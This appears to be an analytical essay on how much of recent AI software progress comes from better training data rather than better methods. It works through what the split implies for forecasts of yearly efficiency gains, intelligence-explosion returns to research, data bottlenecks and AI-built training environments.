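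The experiments give good evidence about methods. The switch to the Transformer accounts for 72% of the explained gain on a logarithmic scale, and its advantage grows with compute. Combining several changes gave a 7.9-fold saving, less than the 21.7-fold saving that multiplying their separate gains would predict. The main weakness is the distance of the extrapolation, from about 10^18 operations in the largest experiments to about 10^22 in the 2023 budgets.

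This way of counting can show algorithmic progress even after developers stop adopting new ideas. In an example from Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, developers switch to the Transformer in 2018 and then change only the size of their training runs, yet the usual method still shows algorithms improving every year.

### Qwen3 and Llama 2

Millidge compares Llama 2, released in 2023, with Qwen3, released in 2025, rather than fitting curves. He describes their architectures and training setups as practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better, so he argues that almost all of the difference must come from the data. He thinks it would take many times the compute to match Qwen3's performance by training on the kind of data used for Llama 2, even if the supply of that data were unlimited.

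The comparison rules out the explanation that the gain required a new network design, but it leaves several others open. Millidge himself says that Qwen3 trained on more data as well as better data, so some of its advantage comes from additional compute. One model also came before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards became widespread and the other came after, and that technique changed the method and the data of post-training together. Some of Qwen3's synthetic data may also pass on abilities from another model, which a comparison of architectures can't detect.

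The benchmarks also favour the newer model. According to Millidge, Qwen3 was trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions aimed at the skills that benchmarks test, whereas Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages. He suspects that Llama 2 would do better on obscure forum posts from 2008, though nobody measures that. So even a perfectly controlled comparison would show only how much the data helped on the skills it targeted.

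Millidge's choice of pair matters too. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum commenter's reply to Byrnes, lists method changes in other open models, including a compressed form of attention that uses less memory and an optimizer used to train on 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike in the loss. Llama 2 differs greatly from those models in both method and data, so comparing it with one of them would not show which caused the gain. The best evidence for Millidge's view is Patel and Han's experiment, which trained models on each combination of old and new recipes and old and new text. The results favoured data, but the experiment covered only small pretraining runs.

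### Post-training has no measured trend

In February 2026, Epoch AI listed the estimates of software progress it could find. Only three concern post-training alone:

- Davidson and colleagues' 5- to 30-fold gains for individual techniques, which have no time attached.
- A threefold gain per year in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages risks from its models. Anthropic calls the figure an informal estimate and gives no reasoning for it.
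- A gain of roughly tenfold from the first reasoning models.

The tenfold figure comes from Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, which estimates how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The estimate relies on the usual relationship between pretraining compute and benchmark scores. It is about ten times as much compute on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and on two mathematics tests.

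Forecasters can't use that number as a yearly rate, because it measures a single jump between two kinds of model. It also doesn't separate the effect of the new reinforcement learning method from that of the prompts and verifiers it needed. Gundlach and colleagues point out that reasoning models cost much more to run, so part of the gain comes from shifting compute from training to use.

The gains from individual techniques aren't enough to estimate a yearly rate of improvement either. Suppose a developer adopts two techniques a year, each worth a fivefold gain. If their effects were independent, post-training would improve 25-fold a year, but if they overlap as much as the small pretraining changes did, the gain would be far smaller. Nobody outside the company also knows how many techniques it adopted, or when.

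Estimating a real trend would require the compute, capability and release date of many models over several years, the same data that the pretraining estimates use, but companies rarely publish post-training compute. Figures exist for single models such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but one model can't show how quickly the compute needed for a given capability is falling. Epoch AI's list of its work on software progress, which extends to September 2026, includes no later estimate of a yearly rate for post-training.

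Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds strong evidence of a speed-up since 2023 on three of four measures. Reasoning models made a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But developers were also using more reinforcement learning and more compute to answer questions during the same few months, so the timing of the speed-up doesn't identify its cause.

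Ho's best guess is that software, including post-training, improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2- and 50-fold, though he says his answer might change from day to day. Some of his doubt comes from comparing GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. Tenfold a year would imply a millionfold gain between them, which he finds hard to explain because their algorithms don't look very different. He thinks that better data and innovations that save more compute at larger scales both play an important role, but he isn't sure that either explains a gain that large.

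### What a 70% data share does to a forecast

Suppose software does improve tenfold a year, and data supplies 70% of that on a logarithmic scale. Data then contributes a factor of 10^0.7, or about 5, and method contributes 10^0.3, or about 2. If the logarithmic contribution of data halves, the yearly rate falls to

10^(0.3 + 0.35) = 10^0.65 ≈ 4.5

If none of the gain had come from data, the same shortage would leave the rate at 10. The table shows the same calculation for other shares.

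| Data's share of progress | Yearly rate if data's contribution halves | Yearly rate if it stops | Years to a thousandfold gain after halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 3.0 |
| 30% | 7.1 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 5.6 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 70% | 4.5 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 3.5 | 1.3 | 5.5 |

Two forecasters who agree on last year's tenfold gain could therefore disagree by more than two years about when the next thousandfold gain will arrive. The overall trend would not show which of them was right until data ran short.

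The assumed 70% is close to data's average share of the joint gain in Patel and Han's grid, which is about 72% across both orders of crediting the two changes. The share is 52% or 92% depending on which change gets credit first. If data's contribution halved, the yearly rate would be 5.5 with the lower share and 3.5 with the higher one. Data's share in post-training might be very different.

The effect on total progress is smaller, because training compute grows too. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of 4.1-fold a year for notable models. Effective compute then grows 41-fold a year if software progress is tenfold, and about 18-fold if it is 4.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, total growth slows by 22%, compared with 35% for software alone.

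Data's contribution could halve if spending on data grew more slowly. Millidge thought it plausible in 2025 that this spending was growing three- to fourfold a year, like compute spending, though from a much lower base. In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue expects AI companies to spend over $100 billion a year on data by 2030. If data spending grows threefold a year and the gain from data is a fixed power of that spending, data's contribution halves when spending growth slows to about 1.7-fold a year. A forecaster could then extrapolate data budgets in the same way as compute budgets.

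That model assumes that a dollar keeps buying the same kind of improvement. In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt expects much of the improvement in environments to come from learning how to make them better at a given cost, and thinks this may matter more than larger budgets. If he is right, a forecaster who fits a curve to spending alone will attribute gains from know-how to spending, and will expect too sharp a slowdown when budgets level off.

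### Progress with compute held fixed

The split matters most in forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves rapidly without a matching increase in chips. Models of this scenario depend on the returns to research, usually called r. If doubling cumulative research effort doubles software efficiency, r is 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, r is 2. Improvement speeds up with each round if r is above 1 and dies out if r is below 1.

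Faster software progress makes r larger, because the same past effort must have achieved more. Suppose cumulative research effort has quadrupled each year, which is two doublings, while software efficiency has improved tenfold, or 3.3 doublings. Then r is about 1.7. But if 70% of the improvement came from data that AI systems could not produce, only 1.0 doubling came from research they could take over, and r falls to 0.5. If they could reproduce half of the data gains, r would be 1.1. In this invented case, r exceeds 1, the threshold for an explosion, only if AI systems can replace more than about 43% of the data gains. Estimates of overall software progress do not measure the share they can replace.

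Compute may limit methods and data differently. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that much algorithmic progress came from scaling up a few old ideas, a source of progress that disappears when compute stops growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses figures from the earlier version of the Gundlach paper to estimate that, between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold along the actual path of growing compute but only 155-fold at a fixed 10^18 operations. Those gains correspond to doubling times of about 7 and 13 months.

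Epoch AI thinks this bottleneck may apply less to gains from data, such as those from better environments. As evidence, Ho notes that capabilities improved in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by methods that need scale. The compute argument led him to consider an explosion less likely than before, and he gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold gain in a single year.

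Gains from data might also depend on scale. Forethought describes research claiming that filtering text helps small training runs but becomes less useful as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. Reinforcement learning environments may instead become more useful with scale. Reinforcement learning needs a model that sometimes succeeds, and small models level off at much lower scores, so an excellent set of environments could help a strong model far more than a weak one. Forethought thinks post-training gains probably grow with scale, but acknowledges that no experiment has measured how. The claim that compute does not bottleneck data improvements is therefore still a guess, and it concerns the most important part of the forecast.

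### Whether a shortage of data stops the acceleration

In its September 2026 article on data bottlenecks, Forethought expects a shortage of data to slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating. One reason is that researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment, so the explosion doesn't need a growing supply.

The newest part of the argument is what the article calls a paradigm tax. Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of posts, tutorials and programs, not from the original paper alone. When an AI system invents a replacement, no such material will exist for it. The system may be worse at using its own invention than the older techniques, and it would have to generate many varied examples to catch up.

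Forethought expects a shortage of human data to delay every step by a similar proportion, which is why it thinks progress would still accelerate. For example, if successive rounds of progress would take 12, 8 and 5.3 months with plentiful data, and the shortage makes each round 50% longer, they would take 18, 12 and 8 months. Progress would be slower, but each round would still be shorter than the one before. Forethought would be surprised if the shortage made the whole process take more than twice as long.

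The conclusion depends on the delay staying proportional. If data became harder to construct with each round, so that the first took 1.5 times as long, the second 2.25 times and the third 3.4 times, each would take about 18 months and progress would not accelerate. Forethought gives reasons to expect the delay to stay proportional but has no measurements of it. It suggests looking at fields where developers' data is already close to the best that human experts can produce. If software progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

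Critics quoted by Transformer expect longer delays. Tom Reed, the former GovAI researcher, argues that even if every employee at the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, months of recording would produce only a first attempt, which would probably fail. He expects such difficulties to add several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for AI developers, says that there are only so many leading specialists to hire and that scaling too quickly produces "slop". He benefits if developers think good environments are scarce, but he also sees the difficulties directly.

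Forethought, like Reed, considers data bottlenecks plausible before AI can do its own research, since public data contains plenty of code but few examples of good research judgement. The two differ mainly over what happens after that, especially whether AI systems will find a way to learn from far less data. Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks they will, because people already learn to drive in about 20 hours. Reed doubts that even a very good automated researcher would find new paradigms quickly. If Davidson is right, past data spending is a poor guide to how much data future systems will need, and the 70% in the example would soon stop applying.

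### Environments that AI systems build

A shortage of data would matter less if models could build their own environments, train in them and then build better ones. Greenblatt thinks such a loop could in principle accelerate progress. But he wrote in 2025 that he didn't expect it to show up much in overall progress, and that any effect would probably build up gradually. He reasons that models can help people build mediocre environments before they can build excellent ones alone, so there is no obvious threshold at which progress would jump.

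He guessed that engineers need a few days to make a new class of high-quality environments. To do most of this work alone, a model would therefore have to succeed at least 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 24 hours. In 2025, he guessed that models would reach this level in perhaps three years, and he expected substantial gains from partial automation earlier.

Greenblatt argues more broadly that better environments are already part of the trend. Redwood Research's post suggests that they drove a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. A forecaster who extends that trend and then adds a bonus for better environments would count them twice. He also expects know-how about making data to carry over less well to models several years ahead than other algorithmic progress does, so developers may have to keep redoing that work to keep progress at the same rate.

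Separating data from method changes how a forecaster should use this argument. Anyone who extends the total trend can ignore better environments unless the loop speeds them up. A forecaster who models data separately has to choose a rate for it, and an error in either direction changes the forecast substantially. In the 70% example, halving data's contribution cuts software progress to 4.5-fold a year, while a loop that doubled it would raise progress to 50-fold.
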